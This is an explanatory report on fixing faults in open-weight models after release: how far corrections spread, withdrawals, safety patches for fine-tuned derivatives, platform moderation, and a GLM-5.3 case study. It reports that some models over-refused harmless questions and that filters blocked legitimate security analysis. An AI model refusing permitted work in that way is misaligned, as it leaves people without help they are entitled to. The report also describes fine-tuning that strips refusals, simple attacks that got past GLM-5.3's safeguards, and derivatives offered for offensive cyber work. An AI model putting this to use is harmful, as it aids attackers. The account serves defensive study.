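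### Repeating the fine-tuning

People who use Alder itself can switch to the corrected version, but the software firm would lose its customer-service training, which exists only as changes to the old weights. It has to train the corrected Alder again, which means finding the original transcripts, settings and code, paying for computing time, and checking the result as thoroughly as it did the first time. If a contractor did the work two years ago, or the firm has since deleted the transcripts for privacy reasons, it may not be able to repeat the training.

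If a firm's changes are in an adapter, which is a small separate file, the firm can attach it to the new weights. But the adapter was fitted to the old weights. If the correction changed them only slightly, the adapter may work much as before. After a larger change, it may perform worse or undo part of the repair. The firm can find out only by testing the combination.

The firm also has to judge whether a fix is worth the effort. A filter that blocks the odd string might take an afternoon, whereas retraining could take weeks and might make the model perform worse. Choosing the filter is reasonable, but anyone who builds on Alder-Support without the filter still gets the fault.

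### How much use a correction reaches

The developer can estimate how far a correction will travel by dividing the model's use into channels, such as its own service or copies that people run themselves:

*Share of use fixed = sum over all channels of (share of use × chance of hearing × chance of adopting × effectiveness)*

The chance of hearing is the probability that whoever controls a copy learns of the correction. The chance of adopting is the probability that someone who has heard of the correction installs it. Both should be averaged with more weight given to heavier users, since one busy call centre matters more than a hundred idle downloads. Effectiveness is the fraction of the faulty behaviour that the correction removes once installed.

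The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 30% of Alder's use is on the developer's own service, 40% is through inference providers and 30% is on self-hosted copies, and the correction works perfectly.

| Channel | Share of use | Chance of hearing | Chance of adopting | Effectiveness | Share of total use fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | 30% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30.0% |
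| Inference providers | 40% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 28.8% |
| Self-hosted copies | 30% | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1 | 3.0% |
| Total | 100% | | | | 61.8% |

The correction reaches about 62% of use, and nearly all of that comes from the first two rows. The formula also helps a developer decide where to focus its effort. Doubling the share of self-hosters who hear about the correction, from 0.4 to 0.8, would add only three percentage points, because three-quarters of them still wouldn't act. Persuading every provider that has heard about it to install it would add about seven points and might take a dozen phone calls.

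The result depends heavily on the kind of model. A small model that runs on laptops might have 5% of its use on the developer's service, 15% through providers and 80% on self-hosted copies. If the chances of hearing about the corrected version and adopting it stay the same, the total share of use that moves to it falls to about 24%.

Derivatives further reduce the chance that a correction reaches users, because someone must hear about the correction and adopt it at each generation. In the example, a self-hoster has a one-in-ten chance of doing both. If the software firm has the same chance of retraining Alder-Support, and each of its self-hosting customers has the same chance of installing the new version, each of those customers has a one-in-a-hundred chance of receiving the correction.

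These totals describe ordinary use, so they are a fair guide to harm that affects ordinary users at random, such as the leak of an order record, but they overstate the correction's effect on deliberate harm. A fraudster who wants the faulty behaviour will not install the correction, and has good reason to avoid services where the developer or a provider might install it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 90% of deliberate misuse of Alder takes place on self-hosted copies whose owners never update, with the rest split evenly between the developer's service and the providers. The correction that reached 62% of use then reaches about 9% of misuse. Even 9% overstates the effect, since a fraudster who loses access to the faulty model on a central service can download an old copy and continue.

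### Models with known security flaws

The closest large-scale evidence on what happens after a public warning concerns a different kind of fault. Nguyen and colleagues searched public code on GitHub for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged as unsafe by January 2026. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in at least one project, with 21,313 references across 5,040 code repositories. Projects that used flagged models had also produced 185 software packages, mostly ready-to-run container images, and 1,239 public applications on Hugging Face referred to a flagged model.

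The flaws could also have spread to other models, because people had built 419 declared derivatives on 136 of the flagged models. The database had flagged 43 of those derivatives as well.

Most of these are file-security faults. Many older models use Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions that the computer runs when someone opens the file, so a malicious file can take over the computer before anyone uses the model. The study also covers hidden changes to a model's structure and unsafe operations that run during use. None of these faults concern how an ordinary model answers dangerous questions, such as one about poisonous gas.

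A known flaw can persist, as it did with one heavily used sentiment classifier. The database had flagged the model's pickle file, but the model still appeared in 449 repositories, and people had fine-tuned it into 24 variants. A safer format called safetensors stores only the numbers. Converting to it requires no retraining and does not change the model's behaviour, yet only four of the 24 variants had moved to it.

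Programmers who loaded flagged models often had a safeguard available too. The researchers looked more closely at code using the most common toolkits and found 533 places where a program opened a flagged file in a risky way. In 261 of them, the programmer had left out or switched off an available safeguard, typically one option in a line of code. In the other 272, the function the programmer used had no such safeguard.

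The 22.1% is a share of flagged models, so it doesn't measure how many users ignored a warning. The study did not record whether projects adopted a model before or after it was flagged, or how many dropped one because of the flag. A model's name can appear in a program that never runs, and the most frequently mentioned model was a dummy that Hugging Face uses for automated tests. On the other hand, the search missed private code and any program that assembles a model's name as it runs.

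Behavioural faults are probably harder to clear up. A scanner can find a dangerous instruction in a file without running the model, whereas a customer has to stumble on the odd string in Alder or a tester has to search hard for it. The file-security flags came from a database connected to the platform, while a behavioural fault may be announced only in a blog post. The repair usually means new weights and the retraining that follows. On the other hand, customers will tell a company if its chat window starts showing them other people's orders, while the company may never notice an unsafe file until somebody exploits it. Deployers might therefore adopt fixes quite readily for faults that embarrass them, but very rarely for faults that hurt only outsiders.

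### Withdrawing a model

A developer that cannot correct a model, or no longer wants to, can stop supplying it. Two of the best-known withdrawals were in 2024, and newer models have long since overtaken the models involved.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 image generator, was trained using LAION, a huge index of online images in which Stanford researchers had found child abuse material. In August 2024 LAION released a cleaned-up version of the index. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that David Thiel of Stanford welcomed this and called for developers to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce such images. Thiel's group had described an older version of Stable Diffusion as the "most popular model for generating explicit imagery". That version stayed on Hugging Face until late August 2024, when Runway deleted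 its page. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research material that nobody was actively maintaining, and did not present it as a safety measure.

After the page disappeared, the model was still easy to find elsewhere. An unconnected Hugging Face account with one member, which described its contents as "legacy deprecated" models, uploaded copies of the main model and a variant for filling in parts of a picture. One stored copy of the account's listing shows 2.36 million downloads for the main model and 476,000 for the variant. Two other Hugging Face accounts also uploaded copies. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes one as a mirror of Runway's deprecated page, and Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* describes the other as an archival re-upload. The inference provider DeepInfra also still had a page for the model, *stable diffusion v1 5*, after the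 withdrawal, with settings for generating images.

Users seem to have learned of the withdrawal mainly because their software broke. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, aki0327 asked Hugging Face's forum for help with what looked like a licence problem. Another user explained that the page no longer existed and recommended the mirror, which had the same content. In *"runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5" taken down*, on the discussion page of a model that depended on Runway's, a user named muhammad-mujtaba-ai likewise told others to switch to something else.

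A broken download is a fairly effective way to alert users, because it affects both pinned and unpinned programs if they fetch the model afresh. Runway missed this chance by deleting the page outright. If it had removed the files but left a notice explaining the problem and naming a safer replacement, people who came looking would have had a reason not to use the mirror. Either way, Runway could no longer stop the serious misuse by then. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse images, and people who already have such a tool don't need Runway's page.

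WizardLM-2, a family of language models from a Microsoft research team, was available for a much shorter time. The team released the weights in April 2024 and took them down about a day later. It apologised, said that it had accidentally skipped the toxicity testing required before a release, and promised to publish the models again once it had finished the testing. People who had already downloaded the weights put them back on Hugging Face under their own accounts.

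In autumn 2025 Google removed Gemma, its family of open-weight models, from AI Studio, a website where developers can try models. US senator Marsha Blackburn had complained that Gemma generated false allegations of serious crimes against her. Google said that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, and that it had never intended the model as a consumer tool. It kept Gemma available to developers through its programming interface and left the weights available for download. The removal closed the place where the public was most likely to take Gemma's answers as fact, but downloaded copies could still produce the same false allegations.

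## Safety patches for fine-tuned models

Many people who fine-tune a model will never repeat that work on a corrected version of the base model. A safety patch spares them from having to, because it is applied to the model they already have. Most research on patches concerns one fault that fine-tuning can introduce, which is that the model becomes less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### How harmless training weakens refusals

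In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both long since superseded, on popular datasets of ordinary requests and helpful answers, such as Alpaca and Dolly. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. The models had become less safe, but not by as much as after training on deliberately harmful examples. They suggested that a model may forget its safety training as it learns new material, or that training it to be helpful may work against training it to refuse.

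*DataShield* (2026) supports the second explanation. It reports that a model fine-tuned on harmless data still recognises harmful requests but becomes more likely to comply with any request. This fits what happened to Alder-Support. The modifier can't easily screen out the examples that cause the problem. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier findings that 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safety, and points out that toxicity filters miss them because they contain nothing toxic.

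Ordinary quality checks may not reveal that fine-tuning has weakened a model's safeguards. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Kimi-Audio, a model that takes spoken input, on harmless data raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded by 53 percentage points on one test. The model's score on a reasoning test fell by only about five points.

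The researchers in these experiments fine-tuned the models themselves, whereas *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) examined models that other people had published on Hugging Face. Its main panel had 14 small models, nine from the Llama-3.2-1B family and five from the Qwen3-1.7B family. One model in each family was the reference, the aligned version that the original developer had trained to follow instructions and refuse dangerous ones.

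The audit used 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts, of which about 40% counted towards the results. It produced four scores from 0 to 100, with higher being better: resistance to harmful requests, resistance to requests for help with cyberattacks, willingness to answer harmless questions that sound risky, and general knowledge and reasoning. The overall score was the average of the four.

On average, the eight other Llama models scored 4.9 points below the aligned model on safety and 4.2 points below it overall. The four Qwen derivatives were about as safe as their aligned model but scored 20.1 points lower on answering harmless questions because they had become too cautious. The safety notes on model cards were a poor guide to these results. For example, one Llama derivative whose maker had used a content-safety dataset scored 14 points below the aligned model on safety.

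The Llama average probably overstates how much safety is lost through harmless fine-tuning. One of the eight models is the raw Llama-3.2-1B, which never received the aligned version's safety training, and another had its refusals deliberately removed. Two more, including the one with the content-safety data, probably descend from the raw model and so had no safety training to lose. Their weights differ from the aligned model's by 18.3% on the study's measure, the same as the raw model's, while the other five differ by 0.9% to 3.8%. The remaining four models lost only 0.6 points of safety on average, with results ranging from a loss of 5.7 to a gain of 6.2.

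Tests on four very small models can't show how common the problem is, but they suggest that anyone who finds an unsafe derivative should check which version of the base model it came from before blaming the fine-tuning.

### Adding a safety vector

One way to restore refusals is to work out what safety training changed in the weights and add that change back. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, call their version RESTA. It starts with the aligned model and an unaligned counterpart that should be as similar as possible in everything except safety. The raw pre-trained model is a poor counterpart, because the aligned model also differs from it in how helpful it is. Subtracting one set of weights from the other gives the safety vector, and anyone with a fine-tuned model from the same base can then add some of it:

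*patched weights = fine-tuned weights + λ × (aligned weights − unaligned weights)*

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the aligned model, 0.30 in the unaligned one and 0.41 in Alder-Support. The difference between the aligned and unaligned weights is 0.20. With a strength λ of 0.5, the patch adds half of that difference, 0.10, to Alder-Support's weight, which becomes 0.51. A computer repeats this for every weight, without needing the software firm's transcripts.

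The method assumes that fine-tuning separately added a new skill and removed some amount *a* of the safety vector. The patch adds back an amount λ, leaving a shortfall of *a* − λ. If λ equals *a*, the model regains its old safety and keeps its new skill. If λ is too small, some of the safety is still missing. If it is too large, the patch pushes the weights past their original position and may damage other abilities. The researchers used λ = 0.5 throughout, although *a* varies between derivatives and nobody knows its value for any given one.

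RESTA's developers tested it on versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat that they had fine-tuned for English, Chinese and Hindi instructions, programming and mathematics. On three existing safety tests, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% for models fine-tuned with adapters, and from 9.2% to 1.5% for models in which all the weights had changed. The models kept most of their performance on the new tasks. Harmful answers also fell on the developers' own test, but this is weaker evidence because they had used 100 of its questions to make RESTA's safety vector.

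The vector's strength is harder to choose when the derivatives vary more. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) applied RESTA at a range of strengths to two models, one fine-tuned on harmful data and the other on harmless summaries of conversations. As they increased the strength, the first model's rate of safe answers rose from 10.5% to 74.4%, but the second model's summarising score fell from 50.4% to 6.3%. A developer that published one vector with one recommended strength would leave some derivatives unsafe or ruin others.

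### A prefix that the developer sends out

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch that changes a model's input and leaves its weights alone. The patch is 50 lists of numbers, like the ones the model converts text into, and the software running the model inserts them before every prompt. It acts rather like a system prompt, except that the lists don't correspond to any words. Training chooses the numbers, and deleting the file that contains them undoes the patch.

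To make the prefix, the vendor picks a safer reference model and collects its answers to a set of prompts. It first trains the prefix so that the faulty model imitates those answers. It then pairs safe answers from the reference model with bad answers from the faulty model to the same prompts, and adjusts the prefix until the faulty model is more likely to give the safe ones. The researchers discarded pairs in which the two answers were about equally bad, or in which even the better one was unsafe. Both stages were necessary, because imitation alone left the model nearly as toxic as before, and training on pairs alone reduced toxicity but made the text much less fluent.

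For Llama-2-7B, the prefix takes up 4.71 megabytes, compared with about 13 gigabytes for the full model. Training the prefix took 1.7 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 96 for the safer model that served as the reference. The reference model doesn't have to belong to the same family, since Aya-23 worked well as a reference for Llama-2 and Llama-3. The software firm could therefore make a prefix for Alder-Support without help from Alder's developer.

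The team tested the prefix on prompts that tend to draw out toxic text and measured the share that produced at least one toxic answer in several attempts. That share fell from 92.5% to 18.3% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.8% to 23.3% for Llama-3-8B, while scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by less than one point. For Aya-23-8B, the share fell from 88.3% to 1.7%, but the MMLU score also fell, from 49.4% to 44.0%. A written instruction to generate safe responses barely lowered the share for any of the three models.

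In a further test, closer to Alder-Support's problem, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on harmless instructions. The fine-tuned models gave unsafe answers to between 68% and 70% of 320 harmful requests. With the prefix, none of the three models gave any unsafe answers.

The perfect score may be misleading, because a model that refused everything would also get one. In all three cases, the patched model's text and its reference model's text had the same perplexity (a measure of how poorly another model predicts the text) to four decimal places, which suggests both models were giving identical stock refusals. The study reports MMLU scores for the toxicity prefix but not for this one, so a buyer would need to check that the patched model still answered ordinary questions.

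Prefixes also don't combine as software patches do. The team trained one prefix against toxicity and another against gender bias, then averaged them. With the averaged prefix, the model produced toxic text on 100% of the test prompts, the same as with no patch. Training a single prefix on toxicity and then on bias, with some toxicity examples mixed back in, lowered the figure to 58%, compared with 43% for the toxicity prefix alone. When the team also trained that prefix on refusing harmful requests, the figure rose to 85%. A vendor that found a new fault every few months would have to retrain the prefix on all the faults and retest it each time.

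Arif and colleagues trained each prefix for one model and did not test it on that model's derivatives. Until someone does, a developer with a hundred derivatives to protect should plan on training a hundred prefixes. Training them would take little compute, but testing all the patched models would take a lot of work.

### One patch for a family of models

Han and Takahashi designed their patch, also called the Safety Direction Adapter, so that one file would serve every derivative of the same base. They gave the aligned model several thousand harmful and harmless prompts and recorded its internal activity, which at each layer is a long list of numbers. At each layer they averaged the lists for the harmful prompts, averaged those for the harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction that separates the two kinds of prompt. The patch changes the weights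 so that each layer's output moves further along its own direction:

*new output = old output + λ × (part of the old output that lies along the safety direction)*

The researchers set λ to 0.2 for small models. At that value, a part of the output that measured 3.0 becomes 3.6, and the rest stays the same. This result is exact for the aligned model and approximate for models derived from it, because their weights differ a little.

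The patch is "low-rank", meaning a few short lists of numbers describe it completely. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights contains about 16.8 million numbers, but its patch needs only two lists of 4,096 numbers. Finding the directions for a small model took one or two minutes on a single graphics processor, with no training. Operators can attach and detach the patch with the software they already use for adapters.

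Besides the 14 small models, the study covered two groups of five larger ones, from the Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-27B families. This table gives the average effect of fine-tuning on each family's derivatives, compared with the aligned model, and then the effect of adding the patch:

| Family and change | Safety | Cyber | Answering harmless questions | General ability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
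| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuning | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 | −4.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, patch | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuning | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 | −7.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, patch | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | +1.4 | −8.4 | −3.8 | −13.4 | −6.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, patch | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, fine-tuning | −2.3 | +0.1 | −3.5 | −8.5 | −3.6 |
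| Qwen3.5-27B, patch | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

On the small Llama models, the patch recovered about 55% of the overall loss (2.3 of 4.2 points). It recovered 173% of the safety loss, raising safety by 8.5 points after a 4.9-point drop, so the patched derivatives were safer on average than the aligned model.

The 55% recovery in the overall score came from safety, which rose past its original level and pulled up the average. The patch restored none of the biggest loss, which was 9.5 points of general ability. Five of the eight Llama models improved overall, while the other three got worse by between 1.1 and 2.0 points.

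The small Qwen models' main fault was refusing too many harmless questions, and the patch made that slightly worse. It regained 36% of their overall loss, but their safety had not fallen before the patch. The patch did even less well on the larger families. It regained a tenth of the overall loss on Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3.5-27B it raised safety by 5.6 points but lowered the score on harmless questions by 7.6 points and general ability by 2.5, leaving the models slightly worse overall than without it. The 27B result on general ability deserves more weight than the small-model ones, because even the aligned Llama-3.2-1B scored only 16.9 out of 100 on general ability and so had little to lose.

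A patch's effects depend heavily on the prompts and settings used to make it. An older recipe raised the small Qwen models' cyber score by 26.8 points but lowered their score on harmless questions to 4.6, meaning they refused about 95% of them. In the main recipe, many of the harmless prompts had come from tests of excessive caution and general ability. Han and Takahashi replaced these with ordinary instructions and tried the new patch on two derivatives that had done badly. Both then answered more harmless questions than they had with no patch, although one lost most of its safety gain. The side effects may be partly avoidable, but two models are too few to show this.

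The study also tested two other methods on the same eight small Llama models. RESTA produced the same overall gain of 2.3 points, but it raised safety by less (5.9 points) and slightly improved the score on harmless questions. SafetyLock, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, raised safety by 5.8 points but cut the score on harmless questions by 13.8. A retailer that cares most about answering customers' harmless questions might prefer RESTA.

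All these figures depend on unreliable scoring. Three AI models judged each response, usually by choosing between two labels such as "refusal" and "accept", and the majority decided. The three agreed on only 22.4% of responses, while random choices between two labels would agree 25% of the time. The small Llama models' safety gain of 8.5 points would have been a loss of 0.1 points if either of two judges had decided alone, and a gain of 12.1 if the third had. A separate AI model agreed with the majority on 79% of a sample from one safety test, but on only 53% of a sample from one cyber test. The safety gain is plausible but its size is uncertain, and the cyber results are weak evidence.

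### Training a patch on simulated damage

Li and colleagues' own method, also called TRACE, offers stronger evidence that one patch can work on many derivatives. They fine-tuned a copy of the base model in steps that gradually weakened its safety. After each step, they trained the same low-rank patch to restore refusals without hurting performance on ordinary tasks. Because this trained the patch on many degrees of damage, they could add it to other models from the same base without choosing a strength for each.

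The patch was tested on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B after they were fine-tuned on datasets not used to make the patch. Some of these datasets were entirely harmful, and others mixed harmful examples with conversation summaries, database queries or mathematics problems. Without the patch, the models gave safe answers to between 1% and 20% of harmful requests. With it, they did so at least 94% of the time, and their scores on the ordinary tasks changed by no more than 1.7 points. With RESTA, one of the Llama models gave safe answers 99% of the time, but two others did so only 15% and 8% of the time.

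The tests leave out some of what matters for Alder-Support. The researchers measured safety only on models whose training data included harmful examples, so the results don't directly show whether a patch restores refusals lost through harmless training, although a patch that repairs the heavier damage may well repair the lighter. The ordinary tasks, such as summarizing a chat between friends, didn't involve questions that sound risky, so the study could have missed the excessive caution that Han and Takahashi found.

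The setting was also more favourable to patching than an open release. A company fine-tuned models for its customers, applied the patch and kept the weights on its own servers, so even a customer who had deliberately uploaded harmful data could not remove the patch. An inference provider that hosts derivatives of open-weight models could apply patches in the same way.

### When a patch is useful

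A patch suits the software firm in the cleaning-products example fairly well, because the firm wants to fix the fault and knows that its model came from Alder. If Alder's developer published a family patch, the firm could attach it to Alder-Support within a day and keep its customer-service training. The retailer could also attach the patch itself, without waiting for the firm. Under the invented figures used earlier, that would raise a self-hosting customer's chance of receiving the fix from one in a hundred to one in ten, if the notice made clear that the patch covered Alder-Support. The patch might still repair only part of the fault.

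Whoever attaches the patch has to test the result. The retailer should check that its chat window no longer gives instructions for making poisonous gas and still answers customers who ask whether they can use bleach on a sofa cover. Han and Takahashi recommend comparing the model with and without the patch before release, and regard an untested patch as a stopgap for low-stakes uses.

The operator also needs to know which base model the fine-tuned model came from. The safety directions for the small Llama and Qwen models were almost unrelated, so a patch for one family can't be expected to work on the other. If the base model isn't documented, someone first has to identify it from the fine-tuned model's weights or outputs. Even a patch for the right base model may not fit a heavily altered derivative. One patch attached only partly to a Qwen3.5-27B derivative because the shapes of some weight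 matrices didn't match.

Patches that restore refusals would not help with the odd string that makes Alder reveal private material, because the model doesn't treat the string as a harmful request. A prefix might help, since a vendor can train one from any set of good and bad answers. However, Arif and colleagues tested this method only on toxicity, gender bias and harmful requests.

These patches can do little about a safeguard that someone removed on purpose, because people who want the model without the safeguard can leave the patch off or detach it. Even when the researchers attached the Safety Direction Adapter to three derivatives whose makers had removed the refusals, overall scores changed by only +1.1, −0.8 and −2.3 points.

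Evidence on determined attackers who can only send prompts is also limited. Neither Han and Takahashi nor Li and colleagues tested prompts that an attacker had tuned against the patched model. Arif and colleagues tried three kinds of attack, all of which succeeded every time against the unpatched models and never against the patched ones. But one attack was simplified and another had only five attempts per request, and the researchers say that stronger attacks remain an open question. Publishing a patch also carries some risk, because knowing how to strengthen a model's refusals could help people weaken them. Han and Takahashi therefore plan to review their patches for misuse and release them in stages.

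## Removal and restriction by hosting platforms and inference providers

People who want the "uncensored" edition of Alder-Support won't apply a safety patch to it. Hosting platforms and inference providers can still make that edition harder to get or use, and they don't need its maker's consent.

### What a hosting platform can do

Deleting a model removes both its page and its files, as when Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5. Disabling a model blocks access to the files but leaves the page, where the platform can post an explanation.

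Gating limits access to people who meet a condition, such as logging in and accepting terms, or getting the uploader's approval. Requiring people to accept terms will stop hardly anyone who wants the model for a particular purpose, but it prevents anonymous downloads and leaves a list of accounts that somebody could later warn about a fault. A platform can also put a warning label on the model's page, or keep the model out of search results and lists of popular models. Those measures affect people who are browsing, but not programs that download the model by name. The platform can also scan files for malicious code and show the result beside each one.

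Platforms decided case by case how to use these powers. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) examines early incidents on Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models. One concerned GPT-4chan, a language model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned in 2022 on posts from a message board notorious for abuse. Hugging Face first left the model up with warnings and disabled the feature that let visitors try it on the site. As criticism grew, it also blocked downloads.

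A moderator can judge a photograph by looking at it, but Gorwa and Veale argue that models are harder to moderate because they can both contain content and serve as open-ended tools. GPT-4chan was a fairly easy case because it was trained on abusive posts and readily produced more of them. The uncensored Alder-Support is a harder case because it contains nothing offensive that a moderator could point to, and it will write either a polite letter or a fraudulent one, depending on the user.

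### What an inference provider can do

An inference provider has more control over a model's users than a hosting platform does, but it reaches only its own customers. Suppose the furniture retailer rents Alder-Support from a provider instead of running its own copy. If the provider loads a corrected version on Tuesday night, every customer is using it on Wednesday morning, including those who never read notices. However, a product built around the old version may then behave differently, and its owner may not know why. The provider can reduce this problem by offering both versions for a few weeks before switching off the old one.

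The provider can also run a separate program, often a small model itself, that checks each request before it reaches the main model and each answer before it reaches the customer. Because this filter sits outside the weights, the customer can't remove it, and it still works when the main model no longer refuses harmful requests. Filters can also deal with faults unrelated to refusals, such as Alder's odd string.

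An inference provider can also restrict who uses a model by closing accounts, asking for proof of identity or reserving some models for customers it has checked. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. A provider of open-weight models could set the same condition, but a customer it turns away may find another provider with the same weights, an option that may not exist for a closed model.

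This also weakens filters. In a hypothetical case, four large providers carry 90% of a model's hosted traffic, and all four install a good filter. The filter then covers 90% of ordinary customers, but a fraudster needs only one unfiltered provider among the rest.

Filters also hinder legitimate security work. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face. The company tried to analyse the attack using leading models behind commercial interfaces, but the attempt failed, according to *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026). The analysis required submitting large volumes of real attack material, which a filter can easily mistake for an attack. Boudier advises security teams to have an open-weight model running on their own machines before they need it. *GLM-5.3* (KIberblick, 2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, mentions a similar case in August, when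 a commercial model refused to help the maintainer of an open-source project analyse a flaw in that project.

People who use very large models depend most on providers, because quantising does not shrink these models enough for ordinary computers. GLM-5.3, which Z.AI released in August 2026, has about 753 billion weights and fills 1,508 gigabytes at full precision. The smallest quantised copy that KIberblick lists takes up 217 gigabytes and loses a good deal of quality. A desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, costing a little over €10,000, could just about load a 467-gigabyte copy. Most people who want to use the model will therefore rent access to it.

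Anyone can bypass an inference provider without owning hardware, by renting bare machines from a cloud company and loading weights onto them. The cloud company supplies the computers but has no part in choosing or running the model. According to Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, using a model of this class once required admission to an access programme for vetted defenders and now requires only paying to rent machines.

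The measures differ in whom they affect:

| Measure | Whom it affects | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Platform deletes or disables a model | Everyone who downloads it afresh from that site | Holders of saved copies; users of other sites |
| Platform gates a model | Anonymous downloaders | Anyone willing to log in and accept the terms |
| Platform labels it or lowers it in search | People browsing the site | Programs and people who already have its name |
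| Platform scans files | People who check the result | Anyone who ignores it; victims of attacks the scanner can't detect |
| Provider swaps the version | All its customers for that model | Self-hosters; customers of other providers |
| Provider filters requests and answers | All its customers, including legitimate security workers | Self-hosters; customers of other providers |
| Provider refuses a customer | That customer | The same person using another provider |

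### GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. The company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that Z.AI needed two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During that time, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. Z.AI had deliberately trained it on cyber tasks, but said in its documentation that the resulting abilities had developed faster than expected.

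In Z.AI's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities. This was up from 77.2 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and slightly ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4, still behind both of those models. KIberblick points out that these gains all came from further training on the same base as GLM-5.2. That base was already in circulation, so holding back GLM-5.3 withheld only the results of the new training.

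Baptista and Chen report that Z.AI said it had built systems to screen risky requests, built others to monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Critics told the reporters that such safeguards become harder to enforce once people can download and alter the model. Screening and monitoring are the most exposed because they normally run on a server, outside the model, and anyone who runs the weights elsewhere can leave them out. The trained refusals are part of the weights that people download.

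The full model's weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, a day after Z.AI released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the permissive MIT licence. The full model's licence is similar but adds a condition for companies that sell access to models and whose group revenue exceeds $10 billion over twelve months. Before any commercial use, they must pass a security review by Z.AI, which decides the review's scope and method. The clause gives Z.AI some influence over the largest cloud companies but not over small inference providers or self-hosters. Unsloth, which publishes quantised models, also released smaller copies on 28 August, so withdrawing the original weights the next day would still have left copies available elsewhere.

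On 17 September the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date", but judged it to be about four months behind the best US models. Anthropic's assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), followed on 29 September. It compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to trusted defenders because of its ability to build attacks. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known browser bug in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56.

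CAISI reported quite different scores on the same benchmark, 61.1% for GLM-5.3 and 100% for the best US model. Vonk explains that CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, while Anthropic scored each attempt separately and counted only complete exploits. Both tested the US models with their safeguards off, so the comparison measures the models' ability. The public can't get the US models without those safeguards.

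Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. After Anthropic's researchers altered their own copy of GLM-5.3 to suppress refusals, it refused 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%. They concluded that Z.AI had released the model "without meaningful safeguards", but acknowledged that defenders could also benefit from it.

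Part of that gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude comes from who runs the model. Vonk notes that two of the three techniques can't work on Claude because they require access that Anthropic's interface doesn't give customers. An inference provider serving GLM-5.3 could block the same two. Vonk also warns that Anthropic has a commercial interest in the argument, since it sells closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, but considers the two companies' accounts compatible. Z.AI may well have spent two weeks strengthening refusals that turned out to be removable.

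Within days of the release, other people had posted modified versions of GLM-5.3. In early October, Hugging Face took down one advertised in its name for "offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker checked the site in November and found that the same uploader still offered another GLM-5.3 without safeguards, behind a form asking users to accept conditions. The uploader said this model refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. A GLM-5.3 derivative from a different account was described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", and its makers said it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not respond when asked why it had removed one model and left others.

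The harm from all this is uncertain. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, argues that the case for banning open models is weaker because nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026). This is some evidence, but the weights had been public for less than six weeks, attackers rarely name their tools, and victims can't easily tell which model wrote an exploit. Later that month, the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

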